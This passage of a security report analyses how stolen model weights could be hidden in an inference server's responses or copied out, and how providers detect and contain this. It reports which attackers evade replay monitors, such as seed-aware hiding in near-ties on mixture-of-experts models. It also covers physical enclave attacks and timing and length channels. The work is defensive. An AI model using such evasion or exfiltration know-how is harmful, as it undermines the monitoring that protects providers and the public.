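The 1% applies to one stream of responses. If the fictional provider ran a separate monitor for each of a million users, up to about 5,000 honest users could set theirs off even with good calibration. The guarantee also assumes that prompts come from the same mix as the calibration prompts, and individual customers don't send a representative mix. Someone who only asks for poems will probably get more near-ties, and so more mismatches, than the average user. The method therefore works better for a server that handles a random share of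 all traffic than for a single account.

### Which attackers it caught

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested the monitor on four models, using prompts from real conversations. For each attack, they built 1,000 streams, each made of 250 responses drawn at random, with repeats, from a pool of 250. The seed-aware attacker hid data only in near-ties, and the researchers tried three limits on how close a tie had to be. A looser limit let the attacker send more data but made the mismatches more noticeable.

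| Model | Seed-blind attack: bits per token | Median responses before alarm | Seed-aware attack: bits per token (streams caught) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.10 | 6 | 0.007 (0%), 0.018 (46%), 0.036 (100%) |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.18 | 9 | 0.010 (6%), 0.026 (100%), 0.047 (100%) |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.16 | 10 | 0.010 (0%), 0.024 (0%), 0.046 (2%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.12 | 14 | 0.007 (0%), 0.017 (0%), 0.030 (0%) |

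The monitor detected every seed-blind stream and raised no false alarms. Against the seed-aware attacker, it did well on the first two models, except at the lowest rates, but almost completely failed on the other two.

OLMoE-1B-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B are mixture-of-experts models, and their honest responses contained three to four times as many mismatches per token, including more at large distances, so the attacker's mismatches did not stand out. The mixture-of-experts design may amplify small rounding differences, but Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues warn that four models aren't enough to show that it is the cause, so a provider would have to measure its own system.

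### Why the older rule failed as an alarm

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues ran the three-class rule on the same streams, with a score threshold of −5 and a rank cutoff of 8. They raised an alarm at the first dangerous token. The alarm went off for 98% to 100% of honest streams and for none of the seed-blind attacks.

The seed-blind attacker escaped because the rule calls a token dangerous only if it has both a bad score and a low rank. The attacker often picked tokens that didn't fit the seed, but always from among those the model ranked highly, so the rule called them suspicious at worst. An honest server sometimes picks a low-ranked token because the seeded noise happens to boost it. If rounding then changes the result in the replay, the token also gets a bad score, and the rule calls it dangerous.

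The false alarms are unsurprising because the streams are long. A stream from Qwen3-30B-A3B contains about 70,000 tokens, so even a false-positive rate of 0.01% per token would produce about seven dangerous tokens in an honest stream. The attack streams had none, so a monitor that also flagged streams with too few dangerous tokens might have detected them.

This is not a fair test of what Rinberg and colleagues proposed, because they left pooling open and never suggested sounding an alarm at the first dangerous token. They designed the classes mainly to limit how much information each token can carry. But if a provider acts only on dangerous tokens, an attacker can choose among about eight candidates at every position and send 3 bits per token. The seed-blind attack on Qwen3-30B-A3B sent an estimated 0.12 bits per token without using any dangerous tokens, which is above the 0.08-bit ceiling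 for that model. The two experiments may have used different settings, but a provider that wants a ceiling of 0.08 bits clearly has to limit suspicious tokens too.

### What an undetected leak adds up to

The highest rate that the sequential monitor missed on Qwen3-30B-A3B was 0.0304 bits per token. If an attacker could use all of the fictional provider's traffic at that rate, the daily leak would be

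$$0.0304 \times 2.5 \times 10^{11} = 7.6 \times 10^9 \text{ bits} = 950 \text{ MB}$$

The 1 TB of weights would take about 1,050 days to leak. With the 16-fold compression that Brown and Mazeika reported, it would take 66 days, and with the better-supported 14-fold compression, about 76. The leak rate is nearly ten times the 100 MB a day that would keep a theft of the compressed weights slow.

To finish in 66 days, this attacker would have to control every server and collect every response, which is hardly realistic. An attacker with 1% of the traffic would need 18 years. The attacker would also have to stay undetected for much longer than anyone has tested. The fictional provider sends 250 responses in about a twentieth of a second, so the experiment doesn't show what the monitor would do over a day or two months.

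More time helps only if the attack pushes the answer to at least one question above its upper limit $q$. Otherwise the bets lose on average, and the monitor could run forever without raising an alarm. Most of the room this leaves an attacker comes from the small calibration sample. If a kind of mismatch never appeared in the 125 calibration responses, the formula sets $q$ at 5.6%, so an attacker could cause that mismatch in one response out of 18 without the monitor gaining any evidence on average. With 10,000 calibration responses and no such mismatch, $q$ would be 0.07%. A large provider could collect that many in seconds, and this may be the easiest way to improve the monitor. A larger sample wouldn't help with the common near-tie mismatches that an attacker can imitate exactly.

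### Conditions that a real service may not meet

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues ran their experiments under conditions that favoured the defender more than a busy data centre would. They processed one request at a time, which removes the changes in batch size that cause most numerical noise. Their largest model had 32 billion parameters, and prompts and responses were no longer than 512 tokens each. The attackers used ordinary prompts rather than choosing ones with many near-ties. On a busier server, honest mismatches would probably be more common and make theft harder to detect.

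The false-alarm guarantee also stops holding whenever the hardware, the software or the mix of customers' requests changes, until the team recalibrates. Turning off dynamic batching would remove much of the noise, but *LLM-42* explains that this severely reduces throughput.

Many services also use speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together. Karvonen and colleagues haven't tested their method on it, but for one common version they propose that the server record whether each token was an accepted draft, a replacement or an extra token at the end. A compromised server could falsify that record, so the verifier would have to ensure that false entries didn't give the sender more freedom. Some versions accept any draft token that is likely enough, and Rinberg and colleagues warn that this could increase the maximum amount of hidden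 data.

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr address calibration in a companion paper, *A conformal layer for fixed-seed LLM inference verification*, due at a security workshop in December 2026. Honest mismatches are more common where the model has many plausible next words, so a single threshold causes more false alarms there than in predictable passages. According to Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues, the companion method evens out the false-alarm rate between the two kinds of text and adds a test for individual responses. Its error guarantee covers a single look at the data, so a team that wants to monitor continuously would still need the sequential monitor. The researchers also plan a version of that monitor that bets on the size of each gap instead of on yes-or-no answers, which they hope will catch seed-aware attackers operating at lower rates.

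## Defences other than monitoring responses

An engineer with valid credentials can copy the weight files to outside storage without altering any response, so even a perfect replay monitor would miss the theft. A security team needs other defences to keep attackers from obtaining usable weights and to block the routes the monitor doesn't cover. It also needs a plan for stopping a theft in progress and a way to trace stolen weights.

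### Denying access to usable weights

Methods for computing on encrypted data are still too slow for large models, so a provider has to decrypt the weights somewhere. Confidential computing restricts where that happens. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs, describes how to apply confidential computing to inference.

The processor sets aside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment or enclave, whose memory even the machine's operating system can't read. The hardware also turns off debugging tools that could show what the code is doing. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, explains that this separates the roles of the cloud company, which runs the chip, the manufacturer, which secures it, and the customer, who controls the data.

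The provider then has to make sure that only the right code gets the key to the weights:

1. The provider encrypts the weights and puts the key in a separate key store. The encrypted file can stay in ordinary cloud storage.
2. When an enclave starts, the hardware computes a fingerprint of the code inside and signs a statement of it, called an attestation. The statement includes a public key that the enclave has just created.
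3. The key store checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with its list of approved code.
4. If they match, the key store encrypts the weight key with the enclave's public key and sends it back. Only that enclave can read the reply.

The GPUs need protection too. Some, such as Nvidia's H100, can form their own enclave and receive the weights in encrypted form. A provider can attach other GPUs to the processor's enclave, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this isn't fully secure, because data travels unencrypted between the processor and the GPU. They don't discuss the links between GPUs, which matter for any model too large to fit on one GPU.

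This design assumes an attacker who controls everything outside the enclave, including the host machine, the network and the storage. It excludes many but not all of the people who run a data centre.

| Person | Does the design keep them out? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Administrator of the host machine | Yes, if the hardware works as promised | They can't read the enclave's memory |
| Administrator of the storage | Yes | They see only encrypted files |
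| Administrator who can edit the key store's rules | No | They can give themselves permission to decrypt |
| Engineer who builds the approved code | Only if others can check the result | They could add code that leaks the weights |
| Technician who can open the server | No | Manufacturers don't promise protection against physical attacks |

If the provider keeps the decryption key in a cloud key store, an attacker who takes over its main cloud account could find the encrypted weights, edit one key-store rule and decrypt them without attacking an enclave. The provider could run the key store on its own machine, but it would have to build a secure one and connect it to the cloud over an outside network. It could also run the key store inside the enclave, so that the key never leaves. RAND's SL4 and SL5 security levels, which are meant to stop state attackers, effectively require this.

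For the fourth row, several teams can compile the same source code independently and compare the results. If somebody has tampered with one team's build machine, that team's compiled file will differ from the others. The provider also has to withdraw approval from old versions. Otherwise an attacker could start one with a known flaw, wait for it to receive the key, and then exploit the flaw.

Even with a perfect enclave, the response monitor is still necessary, because the approved code holds the decrypted weights and continually sends text to users. An attacker who finds a bug in how that code reads prompts could take control of it and hide weights in its responses.

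The two defences can also conflict. If users encrypt their prompts so that only the enclave can read them, the gateway can't log anything that the verifier could replay. One solution is to run the verifier in its own enclave and encrypt the logs for that enclave. Rinberg and colleagues also suggest running the verifier in an enclave, but to protect it from an attacker who has compromised the inference server.

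### Physical attacks and the manufacturers' replies

Since 2025, several research groups have shown that someone who can open a server can defeat these protections cheaply. A team at KU Leuven extracted sensitive data from protected cloud servers with a module that cost less than €50. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) attacked newer Intel and AMD servers with equipment that cost under $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the price at around $170,000. They obtained a key that Intel machines use to authenticate their attestations, which let them run unprotected programs and still pass attestation checks, including Nvidia's check for GPUs.

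For an AI company, a stolen attestation key is worse than a leak from one machine. The key store described above sends the weight key to any machine with a valid attestation. An attacker who can forge an attestation with the stolen key and has a copy of the encrypted weights could therefore decrypt them on their own computer.

The manufacturers replied that their products were never meant to stop such physical attacks. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) left unchanged the company's position that these attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gave the same reason for not planning a fix. Arm had also said that the KU Leuven attack was out of scope, according to The Hacker News (2025). Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has also indicated that no update can change how its current processors encrypt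 memory.

The manufacturers of ordinary server processors don't offer protection against physical attacks, which is reasonable for chips that mostly sit in guarded buildings. But RAND's requirements for SL4 and SL5 include enclaves with this protection, so a provider aiming for those levels has to supply it with locks, guards and inspections. AMD announced tamper-resistant chips in November 2026, but they belong to its Versal AI Edge line, not its server processors, according to TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*.

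Data centre guards don't stop every attacker. SecurityWeek reports that the researchers who developed one of these attacks expect the likely culprits to include rogue cloud employees, data centre technicians and law enforcement. They also warn that someone could tamper with memory modules during manufacture or shipping, in which case the provider's staff would carry them past the guards and install them.

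Two attacks reported in September 2026 further weaken confidential computing. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a small, cheap device that can be installed in minutes. It undermines protected virtual machines on Intel and AMD servers, and on Intel servers it also allows forged attestations. The attacker must also control the server's software, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), which suggests a dishonest operator more than a burglar. XCA's *Mior* (2026) reports that whoever runs the host machine, the person the technology is supposed to exclude, can attack AMD's version with software alone.

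An attestation proves what code is running, but not where. In July 2026, researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden showed that an attacker can redirect a connection from a genuine enclave to a compromised machine without the user noticing. They tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) had pointed out that users of protected virtual machines implicitly trust the cloud company, although the attestation doesn't identify that company.

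One remedy is for the key store to keep a list of individual processors in known, secure buildings and refuse all others. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes that the organisation operating a machine also vouch for it. An AI company knows which servers it owns or rents, so either remedy looks practical. An attacker would then have to tamper with a machine inside a guarded data centre, which is hard for an outsider but much easier for a technician who works there.

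### Removing channels that the monitor can't see

Weights and keys can also leak through systems that don't serve users. Some of these leaks don't need an attacker. Rinberg and colleagues give the example of a fine-tuning job that saves weights to a folder that everyone on a shared cluster can read.

The advice on developer tools is to give each person only the access their job requires, use credentials that expire quickly, turn off detailed traces of the model's internals, and log any use of special debugging features. These measures work against an intruder with an ordinary developer's session, but not against the few engineers whose job is to handle complete copies of the weights, such as those who install new releases.

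Backups need special care because someone who restores one can choose when and where to produce a usable copy of the weights. Rinberg and colleagues recommend using hardware-protected keys for backups, and restricting and logging every restore. They also advise providers to separate the staff roles for training and serving, and to change the keys when a model moves from one to the other.

The key store should log every request too. For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key store offline except when a server needs to load the weights. This suits a small deployment better than a large one. If each of the fictional provider's 10,000 servers restarts once a month, the key store gets about 14 legitimate requests an hour and can hardly ever be offline. The provider could restart servers in batches at fixed times, but it would need spare capacity to replace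 any that crash between batches.

#### Timing and message length

A compromised server can send data through the delays between tokens even when every token matches the replay. If each delay reliably conveyed one bit, the fictional provider's traffic would carry 31 GB of hidden data a day, more than 12 times the response monitor's ceiling of 2.5 GB. Ordinary network delays would blur the signal and reduce that figure, but a team that ignores timing could still miss the larger leak.

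Rinberg and colleagues recommend sending replies at a steady pace and padding or cutting them to standard lengths. The gateway has to do this, because a compromised inference server could choose its own delays and padding. Users get slower replies, because the gateway must hold back tokens that are ready. The defence fails if the attacker controls the gateway.

Padding hides a response's length from someone watching the encrypted traffic, but not from an accomplice of the thief who has an account and can see where the text ends. The replay covers most of these cases because the model ends a response with a token that the verifier can predict. It doesn't cover responses that break off because of a supposed hardware fault, so the gateway could have another server finish those before the user sees any of the text.

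#### One request in, one response out

Rinberg and colleagues also recommend that no message leave the inference server unless it matches an incoming request. A gateway could enforce this by numbering each request and delivering only one reply, to the account that sent the request. It would discard all other outgoing messages, including any without a request number.

Under the rule, the thief needs a partner who keeps requesting data. At the monitor's ceiling of 0.08 bits per token, a 500-token response hides at most 40 bits, so stealing the 72 GB of compressed weights would take about 14 billion requests. Alibaba's alleged distillation campaign, which Anthropic noticed, made 151 million requests. A theft on this scale should therefore stand out in the account records even if no single response looks suspicious. The rule protects a 256-bit key much less well, because stealing one could take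 as few as seven requests.

AI agents make this harder because a model that searches the web or runs commands sends messages to addresses that no user specified, and one request may lead to hundreds of them. If the inference server can contact those websites directly, the rule offers little protection. It is safer for the server to return each search or command to the gateway as part of a logged response, and for a separate machine without access to the weights to carry it out. The verifier can then replay the model's instructions like any other text.

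### Containing an attempt under way

When a monitor raises an alarm, the team has to decide how much disruption the evidence justifies. Rinberg and colleagues propose four steps the team can take as the evidence grows.

| Step | What the team does | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limit the rate | Reduce how much text a suspected account or system can send or receive | Slower service for honest customers |
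| Isolate | Take suspicious machines or software versions out of service and examine their code, settings and access logs | Lost capacity |
| Review | Contact the user, ask about the activity and allow an appeal | Staff time and privacy |
| Escalate | Investigate related alarms on separate systems as one incident and look for a common user, GPU or software version | Possible interruption of the whole service |

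Rinberg and colleagues say that an alarm is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove anything. With a million users and a threshold of 4 standard deviations, the fictional provider gets about 32 false alarms a day, or nearly 12,000 a year. If there is one thief that year, almost everyone the team investigates is innocent. The first response to an alarm should therefore be mild and easy to reverse, such as a temporary rate limit. If each limit lasts a week, about 220 innocent customers will be under one at any time. If each review takes an hour, the provider needs about six full-time reviewers.

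Creative writing and unusual topics are more likely to cause false alarms, so the same novelist could run into a limit every few weeks. Appeals help, and the team can record that a customer's work tends to look suspicious. But the team shouldn't exempt anyone completely, because a thief's partner could pose as a novelist.

A flagged customer may be a victim of the intruder. Because the server generates the tokens, an intruder who controls it could alter responses to honest users and flood the reviewers with false leads. Before accusing a user, the team should check whether that user's suspicious responses all came from the same few machines.

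Human review also reduces users' privacy somewhat. A reviewer can start with the mismatch scores and the machines involved, and ask for the conversation text only if those aren't enough to reach a decision. If the team counts mismatches under pseudonyms, as Rinberg and colleagues suggest, it computes each pseudonym from the account name and a secret key. Anyone with that key could work out which pseudonym belongs to which customer, so the reviewers shouldn't have it.

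Containment works only if the theft takes longer than the response. An automatic rate limit can start within seconds, but a human decision may take days. Containment doesn't stop a thief who wants only a key, or one who copies data overnight at the full speed of an uncapped link. It also fails against an insider who can read the alarms, because they know when to pause and which accounts to abandon.

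If the team confirms an attack, Rinberg and colleagues advise freezing the affected accounts and keys, isolating the servers and storage, saving the logs and working out what the attacker reached. The order matters because reinstalling a compromised server before copying its logs could destroy the best evidence of how the intruder got in.

### Tracing stolen weights

Brown and colleagues tested a forensic watermark that a provider could use after a theft to identify which copy of the weights was stolen, and when. They encoded a 128-bit message by making tiny changes to selected weights in one layer of a model. The message can record the time and the data centre or server that held the copy. It includes error-correcting bits, so the owner can still read it if part of the watermark is damaged.

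Computing the mark took 0.1 seconds on one A100 GPU. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 1.2 million tokens of ordinary training text, as a thief might do to adapt it. This changed fewer than 3% of the mark's raw bits, and the researchers recovered the entire message without error.

They didn't test whether a thief could remove the mark on purpose. The fine-tuning also used only about 1/800 of the billion tokens that they used to repair a compressed model. The mark may survive that much training, but the published result doesn't establish this.

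The owner needs the suspect weights to read the mark, so the method suits leaks like those of Llama and Mistral, where the weights appeared online. If every customer's copy has a different mark, the provider can tell whose copy leaked, fix the weak point and perhaps sue. The method doesn't help against an intelligence agency that runs the model in private, or a company that offers it only through an API, because the owner can't examine the weights.

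Marking each server's copy of the weights separately would make the copies differ slightly, so a response monitor whose verifier uses unmarked weights would probably find more benign mismatches. The provider can avoid this by having the verifier load the same marked layer as the server it is checking.

Brown and colleagues tried two other defences that change the weights, with less success. In the first, they trained a small model for 100 million tokens to make its weights harder to compress. The compressed size rose by only 3% to 10%, and the results were noisy. For the fictional provider, the compressed weights would grow from 72 GB to between 74 and 79 GB. Stealing them at the monitor's ceiling of 2.5 GB a day would take one to three days longer than the original 29.

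The second defence periodically transforms the weights without changing what the model does. Fragments that a thief copied in different weeks should then no longer fit together. Brown and colleagues found that a thief can undo the transformation. They easily recovered a useful version of a single layer, but recovering a whole model at once proved much harder. The transformation might still delay a thief who isn't expecting it, but a provider shouldn't count on that delay when estimating how long a theft would take.

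## How a security team chooses its adversary model

A provider can't run every defence at full strength, so its security team has to decide which thief it most needs to stop. A team that starts by installing a monitor makes this decision by accident, because the monitor's settings already favour catching some thieves over others. It is safer to start from the assets and derive the settings:

1. Rank the assets by the harm their loss would cause.
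2. Choose the strongest attacker that the defence must stop.
3. Write down what that attacker controls and knows.
4. List the ways they could spread the theft.
5. Set a tolerable loss and a response time.
6. Derive the pooling units, thresholds and checks.

Each step depends on the answers from the steps before it. For example, the alarm threshold depends on how many false alarms the team can handle, which depends on how drastic its response has to be. The necessary response depends on how quickly the attacker could finish the theft, which depends on what the attacker controls.

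A simple inequality connects the last two steps. Suppose data leaks at a rate $r$, the team takes a time $t_d$ to notice and a further time $t_r$ to stop the leak, and it can tolerate a total loss of $L$. Then the defence works if

$$r\,(t_d + t_r) \le L.$$

The fictional provider ranks its encryption keys first, because losing one can expose a complete model at once. The weights come second and individual conversations third. Preventing distillation requires separate account checks, so the team leaves it out of this exercise. For the weights, the team sets $L$ at 36 GB, half the size of the 72 GB compressed copy, in case a thief can compress the model further than anyone has reported. It expects the model to be worth stealing for two years.

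### A malicious engineer with one server

The first attacker is an engineer who works alone inside the provider and maintains one of its 10,000 servers, which has eight GPUs. On RAND's scale, this is an OC3 attack. The engineer can install software on the server, read its memory and see its seeds, and knows how the monitor works. An outside partner has a few ordinary accounts. The engineer does not control the gateway, the logs, the verifier or any other server.

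Hiding weights in responses is almost useless to this attacker. One server sends about 25 million tokens a day. If the engineer chose every token freely, at 16 bits each, the responses could carry 50 MB a day. Sending the 36 GB would then take about two years, during which every customer on that server would get gibberish. Natural-looking text carries only about 1 bit per token, so the theft would take more than 30 years. Most of the responses would also go to strangers instead of the partner.

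Copying the weight files directly is a much bigger danger. A one-gigabit connection can carry 36 GB in about five minutes, and no team can notice a theft and react that quickly. The team therefore has to reduce $r$, which it can do by blocking every outgoing connection except the one to the gateway and capping the server's traffic at 1 GB a day, ten times its normal output of text. Equipment outside the server has to enforce both rules, because the engineer controls everything on it. Copying the 36 GB would then take 36 days. If the team checks traffic volumes daily and needs another day to disconnect a server, it loses about 2 GB. These rules don't prevent theft by hard drive, so the team also needs locked racks and inspections.

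The replay monitor has a smaller job here. The team replays a random 1% of responses and counts each server's mismatches once a week, with an alarm at 4 standard deviations. With 10,000 servers, this produces about 16 false alarms a year. At a benign mismatch rate of 1%, an engineer could hide about 53,000 altered tokens (105 KB) a week. A seed-aware engineer could leak more by replacing benign mismatches with deliberate ones, but replacing all of them would leak only 365 MB in two years. The team can compare a suspicious server with thousands of honest ones that use the same type of GPU, so it doesn't need a perfect estimate of the normal mismatch rate.

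None of this protects a key or a customer's conversation, because an engineer who can read either one can copy it onto paper.

### A state service with thousands of accounts

The second attacker is an intelligence agency running an OC4 operation. RAND assumes such an operation lasts a year, but the team allows two years because the agency could fund a second one. The agency has compromised the software that all 10,000 servers share, and it sees every seed. It also runs thousands of customer accounts that look unconnected.

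The team assumes that the agency doesn't control the gateway, the logs or the verifier. To make this plausible, the team has to give those systems separate administrators and software. If the assumption is false, the replay monitor is useless and only the physical limit on outgoing traffic still helps.

The agency could carry out the theft quickly or slowly. The fast way is to use every server at once. The cap of 1 GB a day per server, which held the engineer to 36 days, would then allow 10 TB a day in total, enough to move 36 GB in about five minutes. Tenfold text compression makes it possible to set a single cap of 100 GB a day for the whole data centre, which would stretch the theft to just under nine hours. The theft could happen overnight or at a weekend, so the team should automate the shutdown.

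To steal slowly, the agency would hide data in responses to its own accounts. The team can tolerate losing 36 GB over two years, or about 49 MB a day. At the published monitor's ceiling of 0.08 bits per token, the agency would need to receive 2% of the provider's traffic to exceed that daily limit. That is the traffic of 20,000 average accounts. It amounts to 10 million responses a day, more than three times the peak of Alibaba's alleged distillation campaign. The number of accounts is less reassuring, since Anthropic counted about 24,000 fraudulent accounts behind three earlier campaigns. The team has to judge whether its account checks would detect an operation of this size.

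The leak is easier to detect if the team pools mismatches across related accounts rather than across the whole provider. If the agency altered enough tokens to send 49 MB a day at 2 bytes per altered token, the provider-wide mismatch rate would rise from 1% to 1.01%, a change that an ordinary calibration error could also cause. In the agency's own accounts, the rate would rise from 1% to about 1.5%. The team should group accounts by shared features, such as creation date, payment method or similar prompts, and keep a running total for each group. Because the sender is seed-aware, the team should also measure how close each mismatch was to a tie.

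A slow leak gives the team time to investigate before it acts. About 1.5 GB would leak during a month's investigation, only 4% of the tolerable loss, whereas suspending the first suspicious account would warn the agency. The team can save the logs, find the other accounts, and then suspend them all on the day it reinstalls the servers from a trusted copy.

| | Malicious engineer | State service |
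| --- | --- | --- |
| Detection goal | Notice a direct copy within a day or so | Notice a fast theft within hours, and keep a slow leak below 49 MB a day |
| Pooling unit | Each server, every week, compared with similar servers | Groups of related accounts, with running totals over months |
| Tolerated false alarms | About 16 servers a year | A few account groups a year, and almost none for the alarm that cuts the link |
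| Response | Disconnect the server, suspend the engineer's access and save the logs | Cut the link automatically in a fast theft; investigate a slow one quietly, then reinstall every server |
| The defence fails if | The engineer gains control of software on many servers | The agency receives more than 2% of traffic or controls the verifier |

The defence against the agency may not stop the engineer, because grouping accounts could miss alterations on a single server. A provider worried about both attackers therefore needs both sets of checks and has to divide its staff time between them.

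### Where AI companies draw the line

Anthropic has been unusually specific in public about which attackers it expects to stop. Its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) security standard covers hacktivists, criminal and terrorist groups, corporate spies, ordinary employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It excludes state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, as well as about ten non-state groups with similar resources. The passages that define this scope appear in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong.

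On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 standard, which it first activated that month, to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that the company was mainly concerned that large numbers of people might use an unguarded model to make weapons. It thought this more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a prompt that defeats the safeguards, than through theft, and it thought few employees were capable of stealing the weights.

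That argument is incomplete because having few capable employees makes theft less likely but does not limit the harm from it. One employee who steals the weights and posts them online gives everyone an unguarded model, which is the outcome Anthropic was worried about.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic also defines a sophisticated insider broadly, as one who has persistent access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. The definition doesn't require skill, so the fictional engineer would count as a sophisticated insider. That would put them outside the scope of the ASL-3 standard, but RAND's SL3 is meant to stop an insider like this.

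Cloud hosting makes it less clear who counts as an insider. Anthropic serves its models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as directly. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that Anthropic's commitments cover corporate espionage teams at these companies, and that Anthropic didn't intend "insiders" to include the companies' employees. If that's right, Anthropic has promised to stop a cloud technician who works for an espionage team, but not its own engineer with similar access. If cloud technicians do count as insiders, neither is in scope. A security team can avoid this ambiguity by defining each attacker by the systems they can reach instead of by job title.

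In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* to separate what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. The version in force from July commits the company to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections. It recommends security roughly in line with RAND's SL4 for models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, and for models that could automate AI research. For the latter, it also recommends controls on insiders up to and including the chief executive. Anthropic says it can't commit to these measures alone, because a company that paused to implement them could leave less careful developers to set the pace.

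*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* still placed sophisticated insiders and states with new chains of unpublished software flaws out of scope, and Anthropic believed that no frontier developer could stop them. It also expected theft to become harder to prevent, because new data centres give attackers more places to try and companies' defences improve more slowly than models' abilities. Measures against distillation may also make theft more attractive, because a competitor that can no longer collect outputs cheaply has more reason to steal the weights.

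Anthropic has made its controls stricter without strengthening its promise. Its October 2024 plans, which are still on its website (Anthropic, 2026), included removing persistent, high-privilege access to weights and planting fake weights as bait for intruders. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that a company-wide effort since April has left fewer human and automated accounts with standing access, and that the company's computing clusters now block all outgoing traffic by default. Anthropic started this work partly because it judged its Mythos model capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. Its safety roadmap sets a July 2027 target for further hardening and describes research into stopping the world's best-resourced attackers.

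OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, released in May 2026, lists encryption, approval by several people, staff screening, monitoring for unusual behaviour and restricted outgoing traffic. It doesn't name a class of attacker that these controls must resist, so a reader can't tell whether OpenAI expects to stop the engineer, the agency or neither. OpenAI's October statement that its security programme covers insiders and nation states doesn't settle this, because a programme can cover an attacker without being able to stop them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the company's main safety policy from 2025, had already called for a list of the attackers OpenAI does and doesn't plan to withstand. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting that policy again, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

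Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale. The February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* recommended roughly SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, SL3 for those that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for those that could automate it. The fictional engineer comes into scope at SL3 and the intelligence agency at SL4. The advantage of using RAND's scale is that outsiders can look up what each level requires.

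### What the law requires

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, comes close to requiring an adversary model. Signatories must set a security goal that names the threat actors they intend to stop, including insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state. They must also consider their models' current and expected capabilities. But signatories write the goal themselves, so a company could define "insiders" too narrowly to cover its most dangerous employees.

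California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by "internal or external parties". It doesn't say how capable those parties might be. The EU code requires a company to report the exfiltration of weights to the EU's AI Office within five days of learning about it. But in California, a theft of weights counts as a reportable critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury, so the fictional provider might never have to report a theft there if an agency stole its model and ran it quietly.

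In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, RAND researchers Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied what a stricter system could look like. They examined seven US security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and interviewed experts from government and industry. The regimes worked less well when they lacked capable leadership, clear requirements, checks on compliance or real penalties.

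The researchers compared four options for AI security: government-enforced standards, security requirements for companies that sell to the government, industry-run certification, and voluntary cooperation. Only the first explicitly includes protection against nation-states. It would cover every high-risk developer, with government inspections and penetration tests, and would probably cost the industry the most. Developers would register their models and assess themselves before being placed in a risk tier, so a company could no longer plan for a weak attacker just because that attacker is cheaper to stop. The voluntary options leave that choice largely to the companies.

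### Worst-case bounds or expected attackers?

Rinberg and colleagues call anticipating a "reasonable" attacker "inherently brittle", because a capable adversary may be more creative and better resourced than any fixed threat model allows. They prefer to calculate the most data that any attacker could hide in the responses a verifier would accept.

A defence that holds comfortably against the expected attacker can fail completely against one who is only slightly stronger. Suppose the fictional engineer steals a colleague's session and gains control of the software that all the servers share. The cap on each server would then give the team five minutes instead of 36 days, and the team would find nothing by comparing servers with one another.

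Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes how AI has removed much of the gap in labour and tools between state-sponsored operations and individuals. A security team that chose an OC3 attacker as its adversary model a year ago may now face an individual who can do what then required an OC4 operation.

The bound is a worst case only in some respects. It covers every way of encoding data in the responses, but it assumes that the verifier is honest and that nothing leaks through timing. It also doesn't limit how many responses the attacker can collect. At the maximum rate the bound allows, an agency that receives 2% of the fictional provider's traffic needs two years to take 36 GB. With 10% of the traffic, it needs about five months, and with all of it, two weeks. Whether the team judges the weights to be safe therefore depends on its guess about how many accounts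 the attacker controls.

Pooling also involves guesses, so Rinberg and colleagues leave the rule to each security team. They describe their work as a way to move from SL3 to SL4, which indicates the kind of attacker they have in mind.

The other objection to replaying every response to enforce the ceiling is the cost, which would be equivalent to roughly 1,000 to 3,300 servers on top of the provider's 10,000. Almost all of this money would be wasted against the engineer, because full replay would restrict a channel that needs 30 years to carry the weights and do nothing about the direct copy, which takes five minutes. Replaying a 1% sample is good enough for that case and needs the equivalent of only 10 to 33 servers.

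The full replay helps against the agency because the team no longer has to guess how the data is encoded. If the team replays only a sample, it relies on the monitor to notice any leak that is fast enough to matter. The published tests of seed-aware attackers don't justify that much confidence in the monitor, especially for mixture-of-experts models.

Even so, a team that assumed the worst case in every respect could never spend enough. If the agency collected every response, the provider would have to reduce the ceiling about fiftyfold, to 0.0016 bits per token, and no published monitor comes close to that. No ceiling would help if the agency also controlled the verifier.

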